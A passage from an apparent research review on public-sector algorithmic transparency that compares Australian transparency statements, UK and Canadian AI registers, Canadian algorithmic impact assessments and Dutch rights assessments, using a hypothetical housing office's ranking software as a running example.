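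Fung, Graham and Weil's condition is probably the most useful of the three positions for drafting a statement, because the drafter can apply it to one fact at a time. The family in the car cannot choose another housing office, so a general accuracy figure does not help it decide anything. But the family can decide whether to ask for a review, and the decision letter can help by saying that software summarised the application and that the family may see the summary. The accuracy figure matters a great deal to another city deciding whether to use the product.

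Ananny and Crawford's objection still applies after the family has read the letter. The family may discover that the summary left out a letter from their doctor, but this will not help them unless a caseworker has the authority to reopen the case. Stating where in the process a person can change the outcome, and how to reach that person, therefore helps the family more than a fuller description of the software.

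### Opacity as a principal-agent problem

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that regulators should not take deployers' reasons for withholding facts at face value. Deployers often give respectable reasons, chiefly that applicants would game the system or that competitors would copy it. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts on behalf of a principal but can pursue its own interests because the principal cannot see everything it does. They treat the public as the principal, and developers and deployers, to varying degrees, as its agents. Secrecy may protect a system from gaming, but it can also hide bias, inefficiency or a lack of effort.

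One proposal is that a deployer first disclose the pattern of its system's errors, which it can do without helping applicants to game the system or revealing trade secrets. If the errors differed strongly between social groups or mostly ran in one direction, the deployer would have to disclose more or justify its secrecy.

In the housing office's test, 21 of 300 summaries left out something important. Suppose 60 of the applications included a medical letter, and 14 of the 21 faulty summaries were of those applications. The error rate would be 23% for applicants with medical letters and about 3% for everyone else, a gap that can't be seen in the overall rate of 7%. Under Cofone and Strandburg's approach, that gap would be a reason to demand more information about how the product handles medical letters.

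An organisation need not give the additional information to everyone. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the public, the people subject to decisions and commercial competitors use information in different ways, so disclosure can be partial, staged, tailored to an audience or made through an intermediary. The housing office could publish its error rates, let an independent expert examine the ranking method in confidence, and give a court the full records if a family sued. This addresses much of the concern about gaming, since applicants would not learn which phrases move an application up the queue.

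However, the proposal depends on someone measuring the errors. A deployer that measures its own errors has the same reasons as before to avoid testing or to make the results look better than they are. Errors are also harder to define in a ranking than in a summary, because two experienced caseworkers may disagree about which family should come first. A private landlord might also reject the premise, saying that it acts for its owners and not for the public.

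### Two predictions

If these theories are right, deployers who document their systems voluntarily will describe the purpose in detail but report little about performance. Describing a system's purpose in flattering terms costs almost nothing, whereas a local test costs money and may produce embarrassing results. Published performance figures should come disproportionately from deployers with good results. A large number of voluntary documents with unflattering local results would count against this prediction. Blank performance sections would fit it, but readers could not tell why they were blank. The deployer might have hidden a bad result, never run a test, or bought from a vendor that withheld the figure.

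Where nobody checks the content of required documents, deployers will fill in every field, but their answers will not necessarily be accurate or informative, because a missing answer is easier to spot than a false or empty one. The best test would compare documents written to the same template, some checked by a reviewer against logs and contracts and others checked only for completeness. If both sets were equally accurate, the deterrence argument would be wrong about these deployers, and honesty or professional habit would explain more of the accuracy than the theory predicts.

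## Studies of public registers and transparency statements

Australia comes close to testing what happens when deployers must publish a document whose content nobody checks. Since February 2025, most federal agencies have had to publish a short statement about their use of AI, and two groups of researchers have read the statements. Other studies cover the UK, Canada, the United States and a worldwide set of registers.

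### What Australian agencies must publish

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the Australian government on technology, wrote the rules. According to the DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, each statement must give at least:

- why the agency uses AI or is considering it
- what kinds of AI use it has, sorted into set patterns and domains
- any use in which the public may interact directly with AI, or feel significant effects from it, without human review
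- how the agency monitors its systems and protects the public from harm
- how it complies with the government's AI policy
- how it complies with the law
- when it last updated the statement.

Agencies must also write in plain language, give a contact email address and review the statement at least once a year. They do not have to list individual uses. If the housing office were a federal agency, it could meet the Standard by placing its product in the right categories and stating that a caseworker reviews the output. It would not have to disclose that software proposes the order in which staff read applications from homeless families.

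The Standard requires a date and a contact address, but not a model version, data flow, override rate or test result. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) points out that neither the Standard nor the policy behind it sets any consequence for agencies that do not comply.

### What the statements contain

For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), Pan, Gong and colleagues searched the websites of 173 agencies in November 2025 and found transparency statements from 101. The median length was 498 words, about a ninth of the median for the mobile-app privacy policies they used for comparison. They sorted all 2,923 sentences into ten categories and counted how many statements touched on each. Weatherall and colleagues read a partly different set of 110 statements, some of them voluntary, and looked at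 whether a member of the public could learn anything from them.

The table lists both groups' results next to the eight facts. The percentages come from Pan and colleagues, and the counts out of 110 come from Weatherall and colleagues.

| Fact | What the Standard requires | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task and decisions affected | Categories of use, and some effects on the public | 91% gave patterns of use; 74% covered effects on the public |
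| 2. Provider, model version, last change | Nothing | Many named Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product rather than a model version |
| 3. Data flow | Nothing | Not measured |
| 4. Oversight points and override rate | Uses without human review | 14 of 110 did not address human oversight; rates were generally missing |
| 5. Local test results | Monitoring measures, but no results | 92% mentioned monitoring |
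| 6. Accountable official | Compliance with the policy, which requires one | 11 of 110 did not say they had one; 7 more gave no details |
| 7. Incident channel and reply time | A contact email address | 94% gave contact information |
| 8. Date of the statement | Date of last update | 98% gave information about updates |

Every statement covered legal compliance. The average statement contained 8.2 passages on compliance and 1.6 on effects on the public. An agency can promise to follow the law without finding out anything about its systems, so this imbalance is roughly what we would expect from the theory of cheap talk.

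Pan and colleagues found that 92% of statements covered monitoring, but Weatherall and colleagues report that very few set out processes for monitoring or evaluation. These findings can both be right because the studies used different criteria. Pan and colleagues counted a category as covered if a reader could recognise the theme in a passage, so a sentence promising regular review would be enough. Weatherall and colleagues were looking for an account of what the agency does. A coverage score like the 92% figure can therefore make documents look much more informative than they are.

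Statements about human oversight have the same weakness. Pan and colleagues found that agencies in social services routinely said a human makes the final decision, but generally did not explain how staff review the output or how often they intervene. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the reviewer ever disagrees with the output. Only experiments and field records can show whether such reviewers catch errors.

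Weatherall and colleagues use the term "literal compliance" for answers that satisfy the Standard without informing anyone. In 19 of the 110 statements, agencies repeated or paraphrased the Standard's wording on human review. The Treasury, for instance, rules out any AI that people "may directly interact with or be significantly impacted by without human intervention". This could mean that the public never meets the Treasury's AI, that the effects are too small to count as significant, or that the effects are large but an official is involved somewhere. The researchers blame the Standard more than the Treasury, because the Standard combines three questions in one sentence.

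Other statements were vague about whether the agency used AI. The eSafety Commissioner's office wrote, "We may employ AI across various corporate and enabling functions", which could describe current practice or a future plan. In five cases, the researchers could not tell whether the agency used AI. Fourteen agencies said they did not use it.

Some agencies did much better under the same rules. IP Australia, which registers trade marks, described a fully automated tool that checks them and deals directly with the public. The Australian Research Council gave its accountable official's name, telephone number and email address. So at least some agencies could supply these facts, but the Standard would have allowed the others to omit them.

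Flat denials may be the easiest claims in the collection to test. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, states that "We do not use AI to process claims". One log or one employee's testimony could disprove this. However, the denial depends on what the agency counts as AI, and only 41% of statements defined the term. The Australian Taxation Office does not count analytics that follow fixed rules as AI. Pan and colleagues note that an agency could derive such rules from data, freeze them, and leave the resulting system out of its statement, even though it may carry the same risks as the model it came from. A change to Australia's Privacy Act may expose some of these systems by requiring the organisations it covers, including many federal agencies, to describe automated decision-making in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026.

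Few members of the public would find the statements easy to read. Pan and colleagues used a readability formula, which gave a median score of about 14, or college-level reading. They also used the language model GPT-5 to mark each statement on four plain-language criteria, and no statement passed the criterion for simple words. The second result is weaker evidence, because GPT-5 flagged words as ordinary as "assess" and "prepare", and other documents from the same departments scored only slightly better.

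### Who had to publish, and who decided

Many of the transparency statements were hard to find. In *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025) looked at 224 agencies six months after the deadline for publishing. They easily identified 29 statements and found links to 101 after a deeper search. They put compliance at around 45%, but warned that the policy encouraged rather than required some of the agencies to publish.

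A patient person could probably have found more than the 29. According to the fuller report of February 2026, the first search relied on a program that extracted text from Google results and failed on some file formats and page designs. A refined version returned 110 links. The researchers also missed the Bureau of Meteorology's statement in October but found it in November, and they suspect a redesign of the bureau's website was the reason. Still, very few agencies had followed the DTA's advice to link the statement from a menu on every page, as they do with privacy policies.

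The DTA contacted the researchers after the October article and, in November, gave them a list of 92 agencies, without links. The researchers understood that the list covered every agency bound by the policy and that the DTA considered all of them compliant. Five belonged to Parliament, which the researchers thought the policy did not cover. The list also included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which had closed in 2014 and for which they could find no statement or website. They had also found statements from 23 bodies that were not on the list, and had identified 30 bodies that might be bound by the policy but seemed to have no statement.

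Part of this dispute is over which agencies the policy legally binds. The policy exempts defence and intelligence bodies and only encourages corporate Commonwealth entities, which are legally separate from the government, to comply. The government had not published a list of who was bound, so the researchers removed the clear cases and judged the rest themselves. Some of their 30 agencies may therefore not have been required to publish a statement. But an outsider cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many agencies should have complied, and here the DTA both decided who was bound and counted who had published.

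In March 2026 the DTA put the links in one place, as the researchers had recommended. DTA (2026) announced that all 94 agencies required to publish a statement had done so, along with 20 volunteers. The new list omits the defunct health agency. Its mandatory publishers now include the Australian Skills Quality Authority, which had a statement but was missing from the November list. Outside scrutiny may have helped to correct the record, although the sources do not establish why the DTA made each change. On its *Australian Government AI transparency statements* page, the DTA says it "does not validate or endorse individual statements", so it confirms that a statement exists but leaves the content to the organisation that wrote it.

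The central list keeps no earlier versions, but a group at the Australian National University runs a program that copies every statement daily and logs the differences. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* counted 436 changes across 112 statements between November 2025 and June 2026. Anyone can use the archive to check the eighth fact by seeing whether the text changed when an agency put a new date on it. The tracker also measures how much wording each agency shares with others or with template language. It classes none of the health department's statement as original. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* warns that website redesigns can create false changes, and that shared wording does not reveal who copied whom. Copied text may also be accurate if two agencies use the same product in the same way. Copying becomes a problem when an agency hasn't checked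 whether the text applies to it.

The Australian government tightened its AI policy in December 2025. Agencies must now keep a register of the AI uses that fall within the policy's scope, assess those uses every year, and give staff and the public a way to report safety concerns. They do not have to describe any of this in their transparency statements, so an agency may soon have several of the eight facts on file without publishing more than before.

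### The UK's records and their exemptions

The UK government requires a separate record for each tool, so a reader can at least learn that the tool exists. It first published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) extends the requirement to other central bodies that serve or routinely deal with the public. A tool that staff are piloting or using needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts with people directly.

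The policy gives examples that closely fit the housing office's product. Models that score people's relative priority for a public service are in scope, as are programs that summarise submissions from the public before an official decides. A civil servant's occasional use of Copilot to summarise a meeting is out of scope. The definition also covers statistical models and other complex algorithms, which makes it harder to leave a system out by arguing that it isn't AI. A city council would still have no duty to publish, because the government only recommends the standard to the wider public sector.

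Departments can withhold details that would endanger national security, help people game the tool, infringe intellectual property or reveal commercially sensitive information. The policy bases these exemptions on freedom of information law. Officials are to publish whatever they would release if somebody requested the complete record. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing, though such cases are expected to be rare.

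The policy usually recommends giving a less detailed answer rather than none. For example, a department might describe the type of data a tool uses without naming the sources. If the department withholds a whole field, the policy recommends writing "EXEMPT" there with a general reason. Outsiders then know that an answer exists and can challenge the decision to withhold it. But they cannot distinguish a deliberately vague answer from one written by an official who did not know the details.

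The government is firmer about vendors, warning that using the commercial exemption too broadly would defeat the purpose of the policy. It tells public bodies to state in their invitations to tender that suppliers should expect this level of openness. Buyers can then agree on disclosure while they are still free to choose another supplier. Such a clause would have strengthened the position of the US cities whose vendors cited intellectual property.

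The number of records has grown from more than 70 in May 2025, as counted by Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), to 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on an OECD website. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March that year. This target did not cover arm's-length agencies or tools that officials had not identified. Bello y Villarino and colleagues noted in October 2025 that civil society groups knew of many high-risk systems still missing from the register.

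GDS also reports that in March 2026 it evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Its roadmap describes the work as an analysis of published records and gives no results. Measuring trust, however, would require asking people about it before and after they read a record, and ideally comparing them with people who did not read one. Even a large increase in trust would be desirable only if the records were accurate.

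### Blank fields and fields that do not exist

Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, distinguish two kinds of missing information across 8,368 records from inventories covering 72 countries. A structural omission occurs when a register has no field for a fact, and a reporting omission occurs when the field exists but the agency has left it empty. If an entry contains nothing about appeals, for example, either may be the reason.

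If the register that lists the housing office has no field for an override rate, we can't infer anything about the office from the missing rate, and the officials who design the form are the ones who could fix the gap. If the form has the field and the office leaves it empty, a journalist can ask the office why.

Das and Guha reduced the registers' differing questions to 23 comparable fields. Every register recorded a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, and most recorded a description, the type of technology and the stage of development. Fields that would help someone challenge a system were rare. Only the US federal inventory had a field for appeals, only the US and Dutch registers had one for risks, and only the French and US registers had one for external evaluation. None of the 23 fields covers the model version or override rate, but an individual register might, because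 the researchers dropped questions found in only one source.

Das and Guha's count of one for appeals may be slightly too low. The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, an early specification for its records, includes a field on appeals, along with fields on human decisions and required training. Das and Guha may have combined the UK fields differently, or the published data may not list appeals separately. Either way, few governments include a field for appeals in their forms.

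The US inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, more than any other, but agencies had filled in an average of only 54.9% of them. Argentina's register had five fields, all of them filled in. Argentina would rank first by completeness, but the average US record has about 11.5 completed fields (54.9% of 21), compared with five in an Argentine record. This comparison is crude because it counts a system's name and its appeal process equally, and US agencies often left the appeal process field empty.

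These blanks count against the prediction that deployers will fill in every required field. US agencies left them even though Bello y Villarino and colleagues describe the US regime as firmer, since agencies must stop using a system if they fail to assess and register it. The prediction assumed that somebody notices missing answers, and with 3,611 US records in the comparison, perhaps nobody does. Or many officials may not have the information and prefer leaving a gap to making something up. If so, leaving a field blank is more honest than taking sentences from the Standard, as 19 Australian agencies did.

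### What Canada's register leaves out

At its launch, Canada's federal AI register listed 409 systems from 42 institutions. Each entry gives the system's name, purpose, intended users, capabilities, data sources, expected or actual results, and stage of development. It also names the developer and any vendor, and lists the official banks of personal information the system draws on. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole register using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms that covers staff discretion and office procedures as well as the technology.

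About 86% of the systems are tools for government employees. Officials describe them mostly in terms of speed, workload and technical capability. The researchers found that these descriptions leave out the people who work with the software. Entries rarely specify how staff learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure. Many describe classifying or summarising documents, tasks in which errors are bound to occur, without mentioning any uncertainty or limits. About a quarter do not specify what data the system uses.

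The gaps matter most in systems that can do serious harm. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool helps flag high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the tool's matches. A traveller who has been stopped cannot learn from it whether officers may ignore a match or must carry out a check.

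Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI as reliable equipment, even though affected people may need to contest what it produces. Their description is well supported because they read every entry. It is less clear who is responsible for the missing information about training and review procedures. None of the fields they list covers these topics, so an agency that left them out may have answered every question it received. Under Das and Guha's distinction, much of what is missing would be a structural omission. The coding also depended on interpretation. One author did the initial coding and the others discussed and revised it, but they did not measure agreement between independent coders.

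The register covers some of the eight facts. It names vendors, including Microsoft, which supplied 46 of the systems, and it distinguishes systems in production (39%) from those still in development (44%). Australian statements that sort an agency's whole use of AI into categories do not provide these details. Canada's impact assessments require more detail than the register does.

### Systems that never reach the list

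Readers of a register can count its blank fields, but they need another source to learn that a system is missing. Das and colleagues noticed that the Canadian register has no entry named Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications and that has attracted wide public criticism. Officials may have decided that it did not count as AI, or listed it under another name. In either case, an applicant who searches the register for "Chinook" will not find it.

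Das and Guha looked for missing systems more broadly by comparing national registers with international collections. For the UK, they compared 133 government records with 135 from Public Sector Tech Watch, a database covering several countries, and could verify only six systems that appeared in both. Norway's lists overlapped much more, with 48 verified matches between 179 national records and 65 international ones.

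Biologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If each list were a random sample of the same set of systems, multiplying the two lengths and dividing by the number of matches would give about 240 systems for Norway and about 3,000 for the UK. The British figure is unreliable because the two lists use different definitions and entry rules, and because Das and Guha may have missed matches where systems appear under different names, which would inflate the estimate. But the comparison shows that neither list can serve as a census, and that a tool's absence from the British register is very weak evidence that a department does not use it.

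New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited New York City's governance of AI in 2023 and published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, the follow-up found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own. It also had no formal process for public concerns about them. Smart Cities Dive reported that agencies were not reporting clearly to the city's technology office or to the public, and that the city lacked an agreed definition of AI. The city had partially carried out all three of the 2023 recommendations.

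The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. This does not answer the auditors, because a list can grow and still be incomplete. The increase may mean that agencies have become more willing to report, or that they have bought more software. The City Council has ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to examine agencies' tools and set up a process for complaints. City Hall said in the summer that it had budgeted for six posts, but by the time of the audit it had announced nothing further about the office's work.

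New York State has had similar difficulty with its own agencies. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) describes the state's first attempt to track AI that directly affects the public, in which only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any. Some of the others may have had none to report, since many agencies have little contact with the public. Agencies may also have interpreted "directly" differently. Officials could easily disagree, for example, about whether to report a tool that orders a queue for a caseworker, as the housing office's product does.

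### Whether the entries are true

Most research on these documents is content analysis, in which researchers sort and count what a text contains. The method is good at finding omissions, and anyone can repeat it on the same documents. Weatherall and colleagues could tell from the text alone that 14 statements did not address human oversight, but they could not tell whether the other 96 described it correctly, and did not claim to. Das and colleagues likewise make clear that they studied how officials present their systems and did not observe the systems in use.

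This limit could mislead anyone who uses such studies to rank deployers. Suppose the housing office publishes an override rate of 11.5% and a neighbouring city publishes none. A content analysis would give the housing office the better score, even if an official there had invented the number. If deployers know that researchers will score their documents for coverage, they have a reason to add sentences whether or not those sentences are accurate.

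Outsiders could test some entries without special access. They could write to every published contact address and count the replies, which neither Australian study reports doing. They could also compare an agency's statement with its contracts, court filings or job advertisements.

Weatherall and colleagues want the DTA or another body to carry out a minimal review of each statement's substance. The reviewer would consider whether people can contact the accountable official, whether the statement makes clear that AI is in use, and whether the descriptions are informative. This would catch the Treasury's ambiguous sentence and the eSafety Commissioner's "may", but not a clear and specific falsehood, because the reviewer would see only the statement.

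Under the British exemptions policy, officials who complete a record have to imagine a freedom of information request for it. Researchers could run a stronger test by sending real requests for the review logs, test reports or contracts behind a random sample of published records, then counting how many entries the documents confirmed, contradicted or left undecided. The sample would have to be large, because Brauneis and Goodman's forty-two requests to US public bodies produced almost nothing useful. The researchers would also need to report refusals separately, since a refusal does not show whether an entry is true or false.

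## Studies of algorithmic impact assessments

Much of an algorithmic impact assessment is a forecast, because officials usually complete it before they use the system. Canadian federal departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can see what the forecasts contain and how much they could check.

### From environmental review to software

Algorithmic impact assessments descend from environmental impact assessments, which other fields began to copy after the United States passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969. Before a company builds a pipeline, specialists estimate how much pollution will reach a river and compare that with the pollution expected without the pipeline. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) compares this practice with later assessments of human rights, privacy, public budgets and software. In 2018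 AI Now, a research institute in New York, proposed that public agencies assess automated decision systems as part of buying them, which would also push vendors to open their products to scrutiny. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires the assessments, took effect in April 2019.

In an environmental assessment, the company that wants to build is separate from the agency that judges the forecast of environmental effects, and in the US the agency can demand changes. In Canada, a department fills in the algorithmic impact assessment questionnaire and acts on the result itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance, but departments do not have to work with its staff on their answers.

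The directive covers software that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. If the housing office were a federal department, the directive would probably cover both its summaries and its ranking. Colorado's law, by contrast, excludes tools that only summarise. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply.

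### How Canada scores a system

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the questionnaire's risk questions are worth up to 169 points and its mitigation questions up to 77. Questions about the system's impact account for up to 52 of the risk points and questions about data for up to 55, so the sources and sensitivity of the data can affect the score slightly more than the consequences for people. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, audit trails, recourse and privacy.

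A department adds up its risk points to get a raw impact score. If it has earned at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels.

Suppose the housing office scored 94 of 169 risk points, or 55.6%, which is Level III. To earn the deduction, it would need 62 of the 77 mitigation points, since 80% of 77 is 61.6. With 62, its risk score would fall to 79.9, or 47.3%, which is Level II, and the office would no longer be required to have a person make the final decision. With 61, it would stay at Level III and the requirement would still apply.

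The duties in the table come mainly from *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a consultation draft by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's policy team. The numbers of reviewers come from the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025).

| Level | Share of maximum score | Main duties added at this level |
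|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | Test the system, monitor its results, offer recourse and publish a general explanation; software may decide alone |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | Tell people about the automation, explain individual refusals, and have at least one expert review the project |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | Have a person make the final decision, prepare for outages, and publish how the system works |
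| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | Have at least two experts review the project |

### One published assessment

Canada's employment insurance programme sometimes has to recalculate a claim when new information arrives. These recalculations have created about 300,000 tasks a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The responsible department built a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise a person's benefit rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme could then close the cases with no expected change and send officers the more important ones.

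Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives this model a raw score of 30, with no deduction, and places it at Level I. Officials used an older version of the questionnaire, which may have had a different maximum score. On today's scale, 30 points would be 17.8% of the maximum, which is also Level I. Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data. Five questions about harm to rights, dignity and privacy, health, economic interests, and the environment added only one point each, because officials answered "Little to no impact" to all five.

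The table sorts some of the answers into checkable claims, promises about future conduct and descriptions of intent.

| The department's answer | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and uses employment insurance data | Checkable claim | The model files or a developer's testimony |
| It identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%" | Checkable claim, once somebody defines the rate | The test results and their date |
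| The audit trail records which version supported each decision | Checkable claim | The log |
| The system has no connection to any other system | Checkable claim | A network diagram |
| The department will de-identify personal information | Promise | The data after processing |
| Officers will check a random selection of the cases expected not to change | Promise | Records of how many they checked and what they found |
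| Officers can override the system, and the department logs it when they do | Checkable claim | The log |
| Claimants can challenge a decision | Checkable claim | A claimant's attempt to do so |
| Officers will have more time for important cases | Description of intent | Nothing, without a target |

The 90% figure is the only performance result in the document, and it can mean two things. Suppose the model closes 10,000 cases. If 90% of those cases needed no change, 1,000 people are left with the wrong benefit rate, and some of them are getting too little. But officials may have meant that the model finds 90% of all the cases that need no change. That would measure how much work the model saves officers, but it would not show how many people lost money. The officials describe the worst case as the model marking a claim as unchanged when the person is owed a higher rate, but they do not estimate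 how often that happens.

The answers about data contradict each other. Officials wrote that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four risk points. They also wrote that it used information within a closed system, unconnected to any other, which earned a mitigation point. They may have understood the questions differently, but a reader can see the contradiction without access to the software. Officials also received a mitigation point for promising to de-identify data, but the only method they gave was "Create a primary key", which means giving each record a unique label and does not by itself hide anybody's identity.

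An officer does a full recalculation for any claimant who asks about a file, according to the assessment. This safeguard is useful and easy to test, but Level I does not require the department to notify claimants, so people whose recalculations the model closed may never learn that they had a reason to ask. Officials also answered that the system could not produce reasons for its outputs.

Much of the remaining text describes intent. Officials used the same two sentences about reducing the backlog to answer six different questions, including one about why the effects on people's rights would be small. They completed every required field, as did the Australian agencies that repeated the wording of their Standard.

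Later versions of the form cover more. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions about which senior official is responsible, who developed and configured the system, who receives personal information, and whether performance differs between groups of people. Officials must describe the model and explain why they chose it. But the sections on the system and its algorithm include no question about the model version, so a department could complete them without stating part of the second of the eight facts.

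### How many assessments, and who reviews them

Departments were slow to publish assessments. In an early report, Research Money, citing the *Globe and Mail*, counted one, which the Treasury Board itself had submitted. Bitar and colleagues counted five at the time of their review. There were 18 by April 2024, according to Western University (2024), and 22 by that August.

These numbers are not enough to calculate a compliance rate. Another federal agency had documented more than 300 AI projects in the 2019–20 fiscal year, but many of them may not have involved administrative decisions. The directive also applied at first only to systems that departments developed or bought from April 2020 onward. Bitar and colleagues suggest that the pandemic diverted staff and that some institutions may not have known about the rule. Canada's newer AI register would be an imperfect check for missing assessments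 because, according to the OECD, officials assembled it partly from the assessments.

The staff review found that departments had released some assessments only after the systems were in use. The directive did not specify when to publish assessments, and it did not require departments to release peer reviews. Institutions that broke the rules could in principle lose some of their authority, and responsible individuals could face financial penalties, but the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive. Amendments made in April 2023 require departments to publish the assessment and the findings of any peer review before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

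Under the 2025 guide, peer reviewers compare the department's answers with the available evidence and confirm the impact level. They stop if they find a discrepancy that the department needs to resolve. Nobody checks Australia's transparency statements in this way. Reviewers should see test results, audit trails and, where possible, the model itself, but they do not have to reproduce its outputs. The suggested time for a review is one to three months.

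The reviewers have limited independence. The department chooses them and may pay them, although the guide lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest and recommends experts from outside the department. The department can also publish a summary, written in consultation with the reviewer, instead of the full review. Some confidentiality is reasonable where a review discusses security or a vendor's code, but a reader of the summary cannot tell what the department left out.

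A larger weakness is that the department's own answers determine whether anyone reviews them. Level I systems need no peer review, so nobody outside the department had to examine the conflicting answers about the employment insurance model. Officials who understate a system's effects can lower its score and avoid the reviewer who might have corrected them. This can happen without dishonesty, because the rule is to pick the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown. The Secretariat could reduce this risk by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to reviewers.

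Such a sample would also allow a fair comparison between checked and unchecked documents written to the same template. Comparing existing Level I assessments with higher-level ones would be a poor substitute because the systems also differ.

Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, who help run the process and co-wrote the staff review, think that quality has improved. Interviewed for *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024), they said that IT departments had often completed the early assessments alone, and that the results were better when lawyers and subject specialists took part. This is plausible, but they were judging a process they oversee.

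Kaye also interviewed William Tao, an immigration lawyer who uses the assessments in his work. They are the main public source on the systems that affect his clients, and Canada's immigration department had produced nearly half of those published. Tao learned most from an attachment to one assessment, which analysed by gender and age a tool for sorting young people's work permit applications. It showed that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. Lawyers had asked for such analyses before, with little success. This is only one case, but an outsider got specific, useful facts from the process, and those facts had little to do with the score.

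### The Dutch pilots

The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) relies more on conversation. It brings lawyers, technical staff, managers and others together to answer a long list of questions, in sessions that normally total five hours. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on fifteen pilots, most of them with municipalities and other public bodies. The Dutch interior ministry hoped the exercise would also prepare organisations for the EU's fundamental rights assessment.

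Participants liked the process, and those who had been sceptical came away with a better opinion of it. Many said they understood the algorithm or its risks better after hearing from colleagues in other roles. In some cases the discussion raised ethical problems serious enough for the group to take the project back to the people responsible. Groups that ran out of time listed actions to take later. One participant said the process had revealed problems beyond the project itself.

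The findings include no case of an organisation altering or abandoning an algorithm as a result. Almost all the organisations had already built their algorithms or put them into use, so the pilots provide little evidence about whether an early assessment changes a design. The participants were volunteers, and Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this made very risky or controversial algorithms less likely to appear. Utrecht University, which developed the method, also supervised about half of the pilots and helped write the report, though in principle it had no access to the completed documents.

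Participants often could not tell when an answer was good enough. They sometimes discussed data quality or performance only in the abstract, because nobody had time to investigate. Straatman and colleagues conclude that the method helps people discuss an algorithm but is not enough to hold an organisation to account. A housing office might learn a lot from such a session and still have nothing to publish that a homeless family could check.

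### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf and colleagues object to impact assessments on more general grounds. An assessment records impacts, which are measures that its authors have agreed to use in place of the harms people suffer. An environmental assessment, for example, may accurately measure the pollutants in a river without recording whether people who drink the water become ill.

The strongest example is an assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 of its role in Myanmar, where critics accused the platform of helping to spread hatred against the Rohingya minority. The consultants worked from a list of internationally recognised human rights. They found, for instance, that Facebook could affect the right to security by failing to remove accounts that incited violence. But they did not mention the refugee crisis, in which about 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh.

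The employment insurance assessment has the same problem on a smaller scale. A person whose benefit stays too low loses money, perhaps while out of work. Officials noted that this could happen, but rated the effect on economic interests as little or none, citing the 90% rate. That rating may be right on average, but the average matters less to the person who is underpaid. That person also had no say in the rating, as officials recorded that they had consulted nobody outside the federal government.

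Metcalf and colleagues also argue that an assessment makes nobody accountable unless it goes to a body that can demand changes, so a better questionnaire would help only partly. They cite Canadian critics who considered scored yes-or-no questions a shallow kind of accountability. The newer form addresses some of that criticism by asking officials to explain more of their ratings, but the department still assesses itself.

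Supporters can reply that even an imperfect assessment makes officials describe a system while they can still change it. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, whose work Metcalf and colleagues discuss, argues that much of the value comes from building an agency's ability to describe what a proposed system does. That matters when agencies buy software they do not understand. The assessment also leaves a dated record, so officials cannot easily claim later that nobody had thought of a particular risk. If employment insurance claimants did lose money in this way, a lawyer could cite the department's written prediction.

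The value of that record depends on timing. Officials who write an assessment after launch describe decisions they have already made, as most of the Dutch participants did. But if they write it very early, they may not know the answers yet. One external developer in the Dutch pilots called this a potential catch-22. Canada's two rounds of assessment are a sensible response, especially if outsiders can compare them. However, departments only have to publish the second, so readers may not learn what the first one changed.

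### Checking a forecast

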